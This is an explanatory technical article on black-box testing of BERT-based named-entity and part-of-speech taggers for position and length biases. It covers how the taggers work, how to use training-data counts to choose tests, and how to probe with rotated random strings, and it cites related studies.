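# Black-box bias testing of token-classification models

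## How a BERT tagger works and what a content-independent bias is

A token-classification model, or tagger, assigns a label to every token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its most familiar use is named entity recognition, which marks the names of people, places and organisations. Another is part-of-speech tagging, which marks nouns, verbs and so on. Many taggers are versions of BERT, a language model from Google, trained further on hand-labelled text. Some of their errors depend on a word's position in the input or on the input's length, and have little to do with what the words mean. A tester can look for such errors from the outside by giving the tagger chosen inputs and comparing the labels it returns.

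Ben Amor, Granitzer and Mitrovic (2023), in *Technical Report*, give an example from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of labelled news sentences. Their BERT tagger labelled "Bitar" as a person when the sentence containing the name stood alone. When they put another sentence from the collection in front of the unchanged sentence, the tagger labelled "Bitar" as an organisation.

### From a sentence to labels

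A BERT tokenizer cuts text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The *Token classification* chapter of Hugging Face's online course uses the first sentence of the CoNLL-2003 training set as an example: "EU rejects German call to boycott British lamb." The tokenizer splits "lamb" into `la` and `##mb`, where the hash signs mark the continuation of a word, and keeps the other words whole. It also adds a classification token (CLS) at the start and a separator token (SEP) at the end, so the eight words and full stop become twelve tokens. When the software processes several sentences together, it fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens (PAD), and a mask keeps the model from attending to them. The original BERT has a window of 512 tokens, which is the most it can read at once, including special tokens.

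Each token then becomes a vector, 768 numbers long in the smaller of the two original models. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, build it as a sum of three parts:

xᵢ = tᵢ + sᵢ + pᵢ

Here tᵢ represents the token itself and pᵢ its position in the input. The middle term, sᵢ, marks which of two text segments the token belongs to. A tagger normally gets a single text, so sᵢ is the same for every token. The model learns all of these vectors in training. If CLS is at position 0, "British" is at position 7 and receives p₇. Adding twenty tokens before the sentence means "British" receives p₂₇ instead, so the first layer gets a different vector for the same word. This is the most direct way position can affect a label.

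The layers themselves run on self-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. These form the rows of Q, K and V, and d is the length of a key. The layer takes the dot product of the token's query with the key of every token in the input, scales the results, and uses the softmax function to turn them into positive weights that add up to one. The token's new vector is the weighted average of the values. The smaller BERT does this in twelve layers with twelve attention heads each, and every token can attend to words on both its left and its right. Because the weights add up to one, each extra token, including a full stop or a separator, takes some share of them, however small. The length of the input can therefore also affect a label, even without position vectors.

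After the last layer each token has a final vector hᵢ. A small output layer holds a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ for each label k, and a second softmax gives the probability of that label:

P(label k at token i) = exp(wₖ·hᵢ + bₖ) / Σₘ exp(wₘ·hᵢ + bₘ)

The simplest taggers choose the most probable label for each token separately. *Exploring Cross-sentence Contexts for Named Entity Recognition with BERT* (Luoma and Pyysalo, 2020) uses a tagger of this kind, which doesn't check whether neighbouring labels make sense together. Privacy Filter (OpenAI, 2026), a tagger that finds personal information, has a decoder that scores whole sequences of labels and returns the best permitted one. Changing the score at one token can therefore change the label of the token beside it.

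When the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the tagger needs a rule for labeling them. Devlin and colleagues classify a word from its first piece only, while the Hugging Face course gives every piece a label. A tester who counts changed labels has to know which rule applies, because under the second rule a surname split into five pieces may be counted five times.

BERT first learns from unlabelled books and Wikipedia articles by predicting the 15% of word pieces that the training program hides at random. To make a tagger, developers add a new output layer with random weights and train the whole network on labelled sentences, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can change every parameter, including the position vectors, so if the training sentences are short and names cluster near the start, the model can learn position along with the words. Because the new layer's starting weights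 are random and the data is shuffled, the same procedure produces a slightly different tagger each time. Devlin and colleagues average their CoNLL-2003 results over five runs.

### Entity labels and F1

CoNLL-2003 has four types of entity: persons, organisations, locations and a miscellaneous class that includes adjectives such as "German". In the usual scheme, B- marks the first word of an entity, I- marks each later word in it, and O marks every word outside an entity. "European Union" is therefore labelled B-ORG, I-ORG. Four types with two labels each, plus O, make nine labels. In "EU rejects German call to boycott British lamb", "EU" is B-ORG, "German" and "British" are B-MISC, and the rest are O.

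Other versions of the scheme are in use. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) describes the original data files, which use I- even for the first word of an entity and reserve B- for an entity that directly follows another of the same type. Privacy Filter has extra labels for the last word of an entity and for one-word entities, so it uses 33 labels for eight categories. A tester comparing two taggers should first convert both outputs to one scheme, because otherwise some differences will only reflect notation.

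Scoring normally works on whole entities. Precision is the share of the entities the tagger found that are correct, and recall is the share of the true entities that it found. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder count an entity as correct only if it matches the annotation exactly. F1 combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the tagger finds "EU" and "British" but labels "German" as O. Both entities it found are right, so precision is 2/2 = 1. It found two of the three true entities, so recall is 2/3, or 0.67. F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.67 / 1.67 = 0.8. Per-word accuracy would be 8/9, or 0.89, which is higher mainly because most words are O and easy to label.

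Under the exact-match rule, some errors count twice. If a tagger marks only "Union" in "European Union", it misses the correct entity and adds an incorrect one. Tagging "Bitar" as an organisation instead of a person likewise adds a false organisation and misses a true person, which lowers both precision and recall.

### Position schemes and the encoders in use

BERT's way of handling word order, a learned vector for each place, is an absolute scheme. In a relative scheme the model has no vector for place 7. The attention score between two tokens instead includes a learned term that depends on the distance between them. Rotary embedding reaches a similar result by geometry. It rotates each query and each key through angles proportional to the token's place, and for a query q at place m and a key k at place n the dot product works out as

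(Rₘq)·(Rₙk) = q·(Rₙ₋ₘk)

where R stands for the rotation, so only the distance n − m counts.

Models with relative or rotary position encodings can also have a position bias. Shifting every token by the same amount doesn't affect them, but putting a sentence in front leaves the CLS token at the start, so its distance from every word of the original sentence grows. The added tokens also take part in the attention. Ben Amor and colleagues found lower scores at later positions in BERT variants with absolute, relative and rotary encodings.

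Plain BERT is still widely used for tagging. In mid-2026 the Hugging Face model hub showed 1.69 million downloads for bert-base-NER, a BERT tagger for the CoNLL entity types, and Hugging Face's *Token classification* guide still teaches the task with DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. Researchers now tend to compare BERT with newer encoders (models that turn text into vectors and do not generate more text). *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026) reports on taggers that find personal information, fine-tuned from BERT, its medical variant ClinicalBERT, and ModernBERT, which uses rotary embedding. *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026) covers three designs trained from scratch: RoBERTa, which keeps BERT's absolute position scheme, DeBERTaV3, which uses a relative one, and ModernBERT.

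DeBERTaV3 is also the base of many taggers with other names. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov et al., 2026) notes that GLiNER, a family of small models that can extract entity types they had no training examples for, typically builds on it. Context windows have also grown. ModernBERT reads 8,192 tokens, and Privacy Filter, which also uses rotary position embeddings, reads 128,000, though within a layer each of its tokens attends only to the 128 tokens on either side. A test that places a word at position 400 is therefore close to BERT's limit but far below the limits of these two models.

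### What a black-box tester can see

A black-box test uses only the tagger's input text and output, not its weights or activations (the vectors inside the network). The output may be labels alone, such as B-ORG for "Bitar", or labels with probability scores. The scores may cover only the chosen label or all nine possible labels.

The difference between seeing only labels and also seeing scores matters most for small effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an added sentence lowers the probability of "person" for some name from 0.95 to 0.60. The label stays the same, so only a tester who sees scores detects the change. Labels can still reveal the effect, but only if the tester tries enough sentences that some are close to the point where the label flips. Privacy Filter's command-line tool lists each item's category, start, end, and text, but no score. OpenAI has released the weights,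 so a determined user can get scores another way. Scores also need care, because when a decoder picks a whole sequence of labels, the most probable label for a token may differ from the one the user receives.

With black-box access, the tester controls the text but usually cannot set the position numbers directly. To move a word to a later position, the tester has to add text before it, which also makes the input longer.

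### A definition of the bias

Let x be a piece of content, say a sentence with one word of interest, and let y(x) be the correct label for that word. Let z be a nuisance variable, meaning a feature of how x reaches the tagger that should not change the correct label. Examples are the word's place in the input, the input's length, the distance from the window's edge, repetition and separators. Write f(x, z) for the label that tagger f gives to the word under condition z. The tagger has a content-independent bias with respect to z if y(x) is the same for every value of z under test and yet, for some labels j and k, the proportion

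P( f(x, z) = k | y(x) = j )

changes systematically with z. Position bias is the case where z is the word's place in the input. A tester with scores can replace the proportion with the average probability of label k.

A finished tagger normally gives the same output every time for the same input, so the probability in this definition comes from variation in the sentences. One can draw many sentences containing a person's name and compare how often the tagger labels the name as an organisation at place 5 and at place 200. If the claim is about a training recipe rather than one particular tagger, the probability also covers variation across repeated fine-tuning. The definition conditions on the correct label because errors can rise without changing the overall count of each label, as would happen if a later place turned as many persons into organisations as organisations into persons.

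Random error does not fit the definition, since it has no pattern in z. A single flipped label like Bitar's is reproducible but not necessarily systematic, because the next name may flip the other way or not at all. Differences between training runs also add noise. Ben Amor and colleagues report an average F1 of 90.66 for BERT on CoNLL-2003 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.18, so a gap of a tenth of a point between two taggers is not evidence of a real difference.

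Social bias depends on content. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may more often miss names that are rare in its training data or follow unfamiliar conventions. A tester can check for this by changing the name while keeping its position fixed, and for position bias by moving the same name to different positions. Both biases could contribute to the same error. When the tagger only just recognises a name, a small change in score is enough to make it miss that name, so position bias might well most affect the people whose names the tagger already handles worst. This is a guess based on how the scores work, and a tester could check it by reporting position effects separately for different groups of names.

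A word's position in its sentence is sometimes legitimate evidence. English capitalises the first word of every sentence, so the capital in "Rose prices fell" is poor evidence that Rose is a person. A capital in the middle of a sentence is much better evidence of a name, so a tagger that gives less weight to the first capital is working properly. Because moving a word within its sentence changes the evidence, and so changes x, z should be the position of the whole sentence in the input.

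OpenAI's researchers tested Privacy Filter on short texts in which a clue came either before the private item, as in "This is my home landline number:" followed by the number, or after it. Recall was 0.863 with the clue first and 0.705 with the clue last. This is good evidence that the order affects this tagger's recall, since the correct label is the same in both orders and the clue is equally clear. It is weak evidence of a content-independent bias, because the wording and punctuation changed along with the order, and the number moved from the end of the sentence to the beginning.

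Surrounding text can be legitimate evidence too. Luoma and Pyysalo's English taggers scored an F1 of 91.70 when trained and tested on single sentences, and 93.44 when they also received the sentences that followed. A neighbouring sentence may give a full name where the tagged sentence has only a surname, and changing the label on that basis may be justified.

This complicates the Bitar example, because the added sentence moved the name later, lengthened the input and supplied new context at once. Ben Amor and colleagues point out that joining different sentences makes it hard to separate the effect of position from that of noisy context, so their main experiment repeats the same sentence. "Organisation" is the wrong label for Bitar whatever the cause, but the example alone doesn't show which of these changes produced it.

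## Using the training data to decide what to test

The "Bitar" error has several possible causes. Testing every nuisance variable at every value would take hundreds of comparisons, and some would look like bias by chance alone. The training set is the best guide to which comparisons to run first. For instance, if names in the training set nearly always appeared near the start of the input, names in late positions are among the first things to test.

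### Counting labels by position

The tester takes the training inputs in the form the model received them, numbers the positions, and calculates the share of words with each label in each range of positions. Raw counts would be misleading because most inputs are short, so later positions contain fewer words of every kind. Numbering word pieces is better than numbering words, because BERT assigns position vectors to word pieces.

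The numbers in this example are invented:

| Position in input | Words | Person labels | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| 6 and later | 4,000 | 200 | 5% |
| All | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |

Suppose a tagger had learned these two rates exactly and combined them with the evidence of the word itself by Bayes' rule. Without that evidence, the odds of a person are 300 to 700 (0.43) in the first five places and 200 to 3,800 (0.053) later on. If a doubtful name has a spelling and context five times as common among persons as among other words, multiplying the odds by five gives a probability of 68% at an early place and 21% at a late one, so the label depends on the position. For an obvious name, with evidence of 200 to 1, the probabilities are 99% and 91%, and the label stays the same. A real tagger won't follow this arithmetic exactly, but the example is a good reason to include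 doubtful names in the probes.

To check that a skew is more than noise, a tester can borrow a test that Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use to find words that are suspiciously predictive of a label:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p̂ is the label's rate in the band, n is the number of words in the band, and p₀ is the rate expected without skew. Gardner and colleagues set p₀ to the same value for every label, but most words in tagging are O, so each label's overall rate is a better choice. In the invented example, the first band has z = (0.30 − 0.10)/0.0095, or about 21. With nine labels and ten bands there are 90 such tests, and a Bonferroni correction (dividing the significance level by the number of tests) puts the 1% threshold at a z of about 3.9. The formula overstates the evidence because it treats words as independent, and the words of one name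 are not. In a large dataset even a trivial skew will pass this threshold, so the list should be ordered by the size of the difference in rates.

In the CoNLL-2003 training set, Ben Amor and colleagues found more than half of the person names within the first five words. This is partly because the sentences are short. Ben Amor and colleagues count about 20,700 inputs, and Luoma and Pyysalo report roughly 301,000 tokens, which implies an average of 14.6 words per input. The first five positions therefore hold at most about a third of all words. Person names are still clearly skewed towards the start, though less than in the invented example. In OntoNotes 5.0, a larger entity dataset, the three classes that Ben Amor and colleagues plot (events, works of art and laws) look more evenly distributed, spreading over the first 40 words.

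When each training input is a single sentence, a word's position in the input is also its position in the sentence. Names may come early because English sentences often open with their subject. A tagger trained on such data could learn this legitimate pattern or simply link names to early input positions, and the two can be told apart only by testing it on longer texts.

### Input lengths and cuts

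A plot of input lengths shows which positions the model rarely met in fine-tuning. Ben Amor and colleagues give these figures for two entity datasets and two part-of-speech datasets, the latter from web text (UD English) and tweets (TweeBank):

| Dataset | Inputs | 25 words or fewer | 50 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL03 | 20,700 | 80% | 3.5% |
| OntoNotes 5.0 | 143,700 | 74% | 7% |
| UD English | 16,600 | 82% | 5% |
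| TweeBank | 3,500 | 86% | 0.1% |

For TweeBank, 0.1% is three or four inputs, so a tagger trained on it has had almost no labelled training data past the fiftieth word of an input. The tester should compare that fifty-word length with the lengths of the inputs users will send.

In other tasks, models can fail on inputs just because their length differs from that of the training examples. Variš and Bojar (2021), in *Sequence Length is a Domain*, trained small models to copy strings of 11 to 15 characters. Accuracy was 100% on new strings of that length, 62.6% on shorter ones and 0% on strings of 16 to 20 characters. They attribute the failures to the models producing outputs about as long as the training examples, which a tagger can't do because it returns one label per token. Their result is therefore a good reason to test a tagger on different lengths, but only weak evidence of what the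 test will find.

The tester also needs to know how the developers cut documents into inputs. Luoma and Pyysalo describe three layouts: one sentence alone, a sentence followed by the next ones until the window is full, and a sentence with text on both sides. Unlike single sentences, full windows contain separators in the middle of the input. They also give the model labelled words at late positions, because Luoma and Pyysalo train on every token except CLS and padding. Their program at first filled the last windows with sentences from the start of the corpus, which mixed unrelated documents, so they added a version that stays within one document. Cuts also matter because a word next to one has context on only one side. Model documentation seldom includes these details, so the place to look for them is the preprocessing code.

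### Deciding what the correct label may depend on

A skew in the counts is a reason to suspect a variable, but it doesn't establish whether the tagger would be wrong to use it. Gardner and colleagues argue that in complex language tasks every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that such correlations differ in kind. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The question is therefore whether the correct label would change if only that feature changed. Eisenstein shows that counts can't be used to determine this, because a feature can correlate with the label without affecting it, or affect it without correlating with it.

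The answer has to come from knowledge of the task. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines an invariance test in the same spirit: the analyst picks a property that should be causally irrelevant to the label, changes it and checks whether the prediction moves. For a tagger, the judgements might look like this:

| Nuisance variable | What to check in the training data | May the correct label depend on it? |
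|---|---|---|
| Sentence's place in the input | Label rates by position | No, if the relevant context stays the same |
| Input length | Label rates in short and long inputs | Not on length, but added text may carry real evidence |
| Distance from the window's edge | Where long documents were cut | Only if the cut removed words that identify the entity |
| Repetition | Duplicate sentences | No, a second copy adds no facts |
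| Separators | Whether they stood between sentences | Not between sentences; inside one, punctuation can change the meaning |

Length is the easiest of these features to misjudge. A newspaper byline may contain only a name, so many of the two-word inputs in a news dataset could be people's names. Length would then correlate with the person label, but adding a sentence after the byline would not change the name's correct label, so length stays on the list. A word's position within its sentence does not belong on the list, for the reasons of capitalisation and grammar already given. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like this, on which the label partly depends, are more common in language tasks than purely spurious ones.

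For a tagger trained on single CoNLL-2003 sentences, the main cases to test would be person names late in the input, inputs of more than 50 words, and separators in the middle of the text. Distance from the window's edge matters only if users' documents come near 512 tokens.

### Working without the training data

The training set is often public even if the developers don't supply it. The Hugging Face card for bert-base-NER names CoNLL-2003, so anyone can do the counts. But Hugging Face's *bert-crf-ner-conll2003* page describes a BERT tagger trained on "an unknown dataset", although the model's name suggests CoNLL-2003. In *Add data attribution section for AI transparency*, a Hugging Face discussion of Privacy Filter, a contributor notes that the model card does not list the training datasets.

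When the training data is unavailable, a tester can ask the developers how long the training inputs were and whether each held one sentence or several. Failing that, the tester can use a public dataset of the same genre, though the developers may have processed theirs differently. Late positions and long inputs are sensible defaults to test because the inputs in all four benchmarks are short. Counting the tagger's own labels by position in new documents is not enough to show position bias, since real names may also cluster at certain positions. To distinguish bias from real clustering, the tester needs correct labels for at least a sample of the text.

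### Whether skewed data causes the bias

Choosing tests this way assumes that models pick up the skews in their training data. Gardner and colleagues found that they do for single words in sentence-pair tasks. Words with a strong skew toward a label raised the predicted probability of that label by 2 to 15 percentage points more than words without such a skew.

Stronger evidence about position comes from extractive question answering, in which a model marks where in a passage the answer starts and ends. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained BERT only on questions whose answers lay in the first sentence. The model's F1 was 37.48 on the ordinary development set and 12.12 on answers outside the first sentence. After training on the same number of random examples, F1 on the ordinary set was 85.06. The task resembles tagging in that every token gets a score, but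 position may well matter more in question answering because the tokens of a passage compete to be the answer, whereas in a simple tagger the labels compete at each token.

Ko and colleagues also cut every training passage down to its first sentence, and F1 recovered to 81.18. Every answer was still in the first sentence, but the training data no longer included later text without answers. This suggests that a tester should distinguish late positions where the training data has few words from late positions where it has many words but few names. The invented example is of the second kind, which is probably more dangerous. CoNLL-2003 has some of both.

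The most direct experiment is on document retrievers, which turn a query and each document into vectors and rank the documents by similarity. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) divided Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had a language model write queries that only one part could answer. They kept a query only if three ranking models all preferred the intended part by a set margin, which left 481,236 of about 2.9 million. From these they built four training sets of about 40,900 examples each, matched for document length. The evidence was at the beginning in one set, in the middle in another, at the end in the third and spread evenly in the fourth. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each set, including BERT-base, ModernBERT and several text-generating models, for 32 runs in all.

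All eight models favored evidence in the positions where it had appeared during training. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, scored 0.672 on evidence in the first 100 characters after training on beginnings and 0.415 after training on ends. For evidence beyond 500 characters, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702. Training on evenly spread evidence cut the position sensitivity index (PSI, where 0 means equal scores at every position) by 56–87%. BERT-base had a PSI of 0.281 when trained on beginnings, 0.371 on middles, 0.533 on ends and 0.136 on evenly spread evidence, which also gave it its highest average retrieval score.

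The 56–87% reduction compares balanced training with the worst skewed set for each model. For BERT-base, that was the set skewed towards the end, and the reduction was 74%. Tagging data usually leans towards the beginning, and the reduction relative to the set skewed towards the beginning was 52%. The 74% figure is also hard to interpret because the longest articles ran to 8,192 characters, and BERT's 512-token window would have missed much of the evidence at their ends.

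Yu and colleagues tested whether position itself caused the bias. With ModernBERT-base and Qwen3-0.6B, they moved the same evidence to different places in the same document. Position accounted for 67–98% of the variation in average scores after skewed training, but at most 2% after balanced training. They also retrained BERT-base with its position vectors set to zero, and the bias towards the trained position almost disappeared while retrieval still worked.

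This last result is the most likely to carry over to taggers, since a BERT tagger starts from the same kind of position vectors. The effect sizes probably don't carry over. A retriever compresses a whole document into one vector, so early text can crowd out late text. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, trace part of the bias in one such model to the token that stands for the whole document, which attends mostly to early text. A tagger instead predicts each label from the word's own vector. Yu and colleagues also used extreme skews, with all the evidence in one third of the document, and real label counts are less skewed.

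On three standard retrieval benchmarks, the models trained on beginnings had the best average score, 0.393 against 0.345 for balanced training, and in two of the three, most of the evidence lay near the beginning. A tagger's held-out test set can reward position bias too, because it usually comes from the same source as the training set and has the same skew. A high F1 there is therefore no reason to skip the position tests.

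The evidence for taggers themselves is thinner. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) lists training data and cutting inputs as hypothesised causes of such biases. Ben Amor and colleagues found that BERT lost 2.3 points of F1 at late positions on CoNLL-2003 and 2.1 on OntoNotes. These losses differ less than one might expect if skew explained everything, but the comparison is rough because the datasets differ in size and labels, and person names in OntoNotes are also skewed. Ben Amor and colleagues' retraining methods, which vary the positions, did reduce the loss on three of the four datasets.

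An even spread of name positions in the training data doesn't rule out position bias either. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025), a comparison of prompted language models in five languages, found that position bias depended mainly on the model. BERT-base kept a PSI of 0.136 after balanced training. For a firmer answer, a developer could fine-tune copies of the same BERT on tagging datasets that differ only in where the names appear. Yu and colleagues needed about 48 GPU-hours for their 32 runs, so a version for one tagger would take little compute.

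## Testing with meaningless text

Counts from the training data can suggest biases to test for, such as the tagger missing person names late in the input. One easy way to test for them is to run the tagger on meaningless text, which researchers call a content-free input. If the words give no evidence for one label over another, any pattern in the labels must come from the tagger itself.

The sign of content-independent bias is a change in label rates with position. If a tagger labels 12% of random words as persons at the start of a string and 3% at the end, and the same words appeared in both places, the words can't explain the difference. Labeling nearly every random word O doesn't show this bias, since most words in the training data were also O.

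### Choosing the strings

No string is completely free of content, and each type can distort the result in its own way:

| Input | Advantage | What can distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| One word repeated | Every place holds the same token | The word may lean towards one label; repetition is itself a nuisance variable |
| Punctuation | Little meaning | Nearly always O in training; full stops look like sentence ends |
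| Random words | Closest to ordinary input | Single words are evidence; neighbours can form phrases by chance |
| Mask or unknown-word token | No word at all | Rare or absent in fine-tuning; some interfaces won't accept it |

Repeating one word is, in theory, the cleanest test of position effects. Self-attention does not encode order by itself, so without position information identical tokens would all receive the same vector and the same scores. Any difference between positions in such a string must therefore come from position information, which includes the distance from CLS and SEP. But a trained tagger returns the same output for the same string every time, so one repeated word gives only one measurement. A tester would need a few hundred different words, with one string for each.

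Punctuation can hide position effects from a tester who sees only labels, because a tagger usually labels a comma O with such high confidence that moving it won't change the label. Random lower-case words can fail in the same way if the tagger distinguishes capitals. It helps to include capitalised words and some ambiguous names, and to pick words that the tokenizer leaves whole, so that the tenth word is also the tenth word piece.

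BERT's pretraining uses the mask token to stand for hidden words, but the sentences used to fine-tune a tagger don't normally contain it, so the tagger's label for it is a guess based on the surrounding tokens. Some software converts the typed text "[MASK]" into the mask token, while a hosted service may treat it as ordinary text. A tester can also enter a symbol outside the tokenizer's vocabulary, which usually becomes the unknown-word token.

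For most taggers random words are probably the best choice, as long as the design deals with the evidence that single words carry.

### Comparing the labels at each position

The tester generates many strings of the same length, runs them through the tagger and records the label at every position. Before comparing positions, the tester should merge the B- and I- labels for each entity type into one class. In the usual scheme an I- label can't properly open a text, so it will be scarce at position 1 even if the tagger has no bias.

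Let pᵢ(y) be the share of strings in which the token at place i gets label y, and let p(y) be the average of these shares over all places. The total variation distance between the two is

TVᵢ = ½ Σ |pᵢ(y) − p(y)|

where the sum runs over the labels. A value of 0 means that place i has the same mix of labels as the string as a whole, and 1 means that the two have no label in common. The distance is also the smallest share of labels at place i that would have to change for the two mixes to match. A tester with scores can average the probabilities of each label instead of counting the chosen labels.

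If all the test strings are the same length, a word's distance from the start determines its distance from the end. In a ten-word string, position 10 is also the last position, so an effect there could come from being tenth or from being last. Repeating the test with strings of 20 and 50 words separates the two, because position 10 is then in the middle or near the start.

### Rotating each string

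With enough random strings, the words at each place will be similar on average. Rotation makes them identical. Take the string "lamp river Grant seven" and move the first word to the end, three times over:

- lamp river Grant seven
- river Grant seven lamp
- Grant seven lamp river
- seven lamp river Grant

"Grant" has now stood once in each of the four places, and so has every other word. Suppose the score for "person" is a(w) + b(i), where a(w) depends on the word and b(i) on the place. Averaged over the L rotations of a string with L words, the score at place i is

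(1/L) Σ a(w) + b(i)

The first term is the same for every place, so the difference between places i and k is exactly b(i) − b(k). In practice, position will affect some words more than others. Comparing the rotated averages is still fair, because every place has the same words, but the size of the difference depends on which words the tester chose.

Neighbouring words matter too. "River" stands directly before "Grant" in three of the four rotations. In the fourth, the string wraps round between them, so "Grant" comes first with only CLS before it. Wrapping also creates a new pair, "seven lamp", which appears in three of the four rotations, so every neighbouring pair occurs equally often. In random text the new pair is no stranger than the others, whereas rotating a real sentence would break its grammar.

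Rotation can't remove the effects of the ends, because the first word always has no left neighbour and the last has no right neighbour. A tester can exclude positions near the ends, or put the same few filler words before and after every string.

The tagger may also treat the first word of a random string as the start of a sentence, where a capital letter is poor evidence of a name, so a difference between position 1 and the rest may be correct behaviour. A difference between positions 20 and 200 is harder to explain as correct behaviour.

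### An invented example

Suppose a tester makes 100 random strings of ten words and runs all ten rotations of each, which gives 1,000 inputs. The tagger predicts "person" 120 times at position 1 and 30 times at position 10. The difference is 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09, or nine percentage points. If the two counts were independent, the standard error would be about

√(0.12 × 0.88/1000 + 0.03 × 0.97/1000) = 0.0116

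The difference is nearly eight times that, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.067 to 0.113.

The counts aren't independent, though, because the same 1,000 words appear at both positions, and this calls for a paired test. Suppose 25 of the words were persons in both places. Then 95 were persons only at position 1 and 5 only at position 10, and the standard error of the paired difference is

√(95 + 5 − 90²/1000) / 1000 = 0.0096

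Pairing makes the estimate a little more precise here. Because the ten words of a string share their context, a more careful tester would calculate one difference for each of the 100 original strings and take the standard error from the spread of those differences.

The tester also needs the other labels to compute the total variation distance. Suppose the average rate of "person" over all ten positions is 5% and all remaining words are labeled O. The distance is then ½(0.07 + 0.07) = 0.07 at position 1 and ½(0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02 at position 10.

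These values need a baseline, because the distance can't be negative and random variation pushes it above zero. With two labels and 1,000 independent strings, chance would give about 0.005. With O at 80% and four entity types at 5% each, it would give about 0.016, which is close to the value at position 10. To get a baseline for the actual data, the tester can shuffle each word's labels among the positions where it appeared, recalculate the distance, and repeat this many times.

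### Empty inputs in prompted language models

Researchers have mostly used content-free inputs with prompted language models, which choose a label by continuing a prompt that may include a few solved examples. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace et al., 2021) gave GPT-3 its normal prompt with "N/A" in place of the text to classify, treated the resulting probabilities as the model's bias, and divided later predictions by them.

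Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "N/A" a 70% chance of being positive and gives a film review 60%. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives corrected scores of 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 for positive and 0.40/0.30 = 1.33 for negative, so the label changes to negative. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, this correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% when the prompt had no examples.

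"N/A" turned out to introduce a bias of its own. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, used it to correct GPT-J, an open language model, on three sets of reviews. The correction biased the model slightly towards "positive", and a longer run of "N/A" biased it further. The same number of random English words did not. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a different failure in a task where the model judges whether one text follows from another. With "N/A" as both texts, the model tended to answer yes, perhaps because they were identical. A tester who fills a string with a single repeated token runs similar risks.

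Fei and colleagues got better results with random words from the task's own texts. They made 20 strings of these words, each as long as the average input, and averaged the model's predictions over them. This improved GPT-J's average F1 by 20% across 24 classification datasets. Long random strings worked better for correcting predictions on long texts, and short strings for short ones.

The choice of vocabulary can greatly affect the result. On a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, GPT-J gave "hate" and "neutral" roughly equal probability when the input was random English words. When the input was random words from the tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. Fei and colleagues measure this gap with the total variation distance, which is about 0.45 here.

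For a tagger, this is a good reason to take the random words from documents like those its users will send, and to make the test texts as long as those documents. Such words carry more evidence, so rotation matters more. A second run with general English words is also worth the small effort, because a position effect that appears with both vocabularies is less likely to be a quirk of one of them.

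*ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) tests models on 1,000 meaningless multiple-choice questions. Each question consists of five to twenty random words, followed by four answers of one to six random words, with the correct answer chosen at random. Guessing should give 25%, but thirteen open models averaged between 40% and 95% when they answered with a letter. When dashes replaced the option letters and the models had to write out the answer, the averages fell to between 27% and 54%.

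Most of this is probably not position bias in the sense of a fixed preference for one position. Nowak and colleagues put the correct answer in the same position in the test question and in the solved examples before it, so a model could score well by copying the pattern in the examples. Some models explicitly reasoned this way. The paper also reports inconsistent accuracy for the control condition, where the correct answers kept their original random positions. The text gives around 25%, but the detailed results range from 34% to 99%.

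A tagger doesn't receive solved examples, so this leak can't occur. But a tester could still build a pattern into the strings without noticing, for example by always putting a capitalised word first. Nowak and colleagues release the program that generates their questions instead of a fixed set, so that developers can't train a model on the test. Generating new strings makes sense for taggers too, especially if the developer plans to retrain and retest the model.

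### What researchers have tried on BERT

No published study seems to have fed meaningless strings to a fine-tuned tagger and compared its labels by position. Two studies come fairly close.

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) randomly assigned one of two labels to each of a set of random strings of 20 full stops and commas. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT to predict the labels, ten times each with different random seeds. The task has no solution, and the models did no better than chance. Kamp and colleagues then applied six explanation methods, which estimate how much each token contributed to a prediction, and recorded the top-ranked token's position in the string.

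If position made no difference, the top token would fall equally often in all 20 places. The Jensen–Shannon distance from this even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.31 for both models. For BERT, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.53 depending on the explanation method, although the models and strings were the same. Much of the pattern must therefore come from the explanation methods. The experiment concerns whole-string classifiers and the explanations of their predictions, so it is not evidence that a tagger's labels change with position.

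Its design is still useful. Kamp and colleagues simulated explanations that picked positions at random. For every combination of model, method and dataset, the differences between their ten training runs were larger than those the simulation produced. Because the pattern varied between training runs, a tester judging a training recipe should run the strings through several fine-tuned copies of the model.

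In *Preserving Empirical Probabilities in BERT for Small-sample Clinical Entity Recognition*, Rehman, Zhang and Yang (2024) trained a BERT tagger on real text with meaningless labels. They replaced the labels in 200 clinical documents with random ones, 60% O and 20% for each of two invented classes. After 30 rounds of training, the tagger labelled 87.8% of the tokens in held-out text as O, when the true share was 59.9%.

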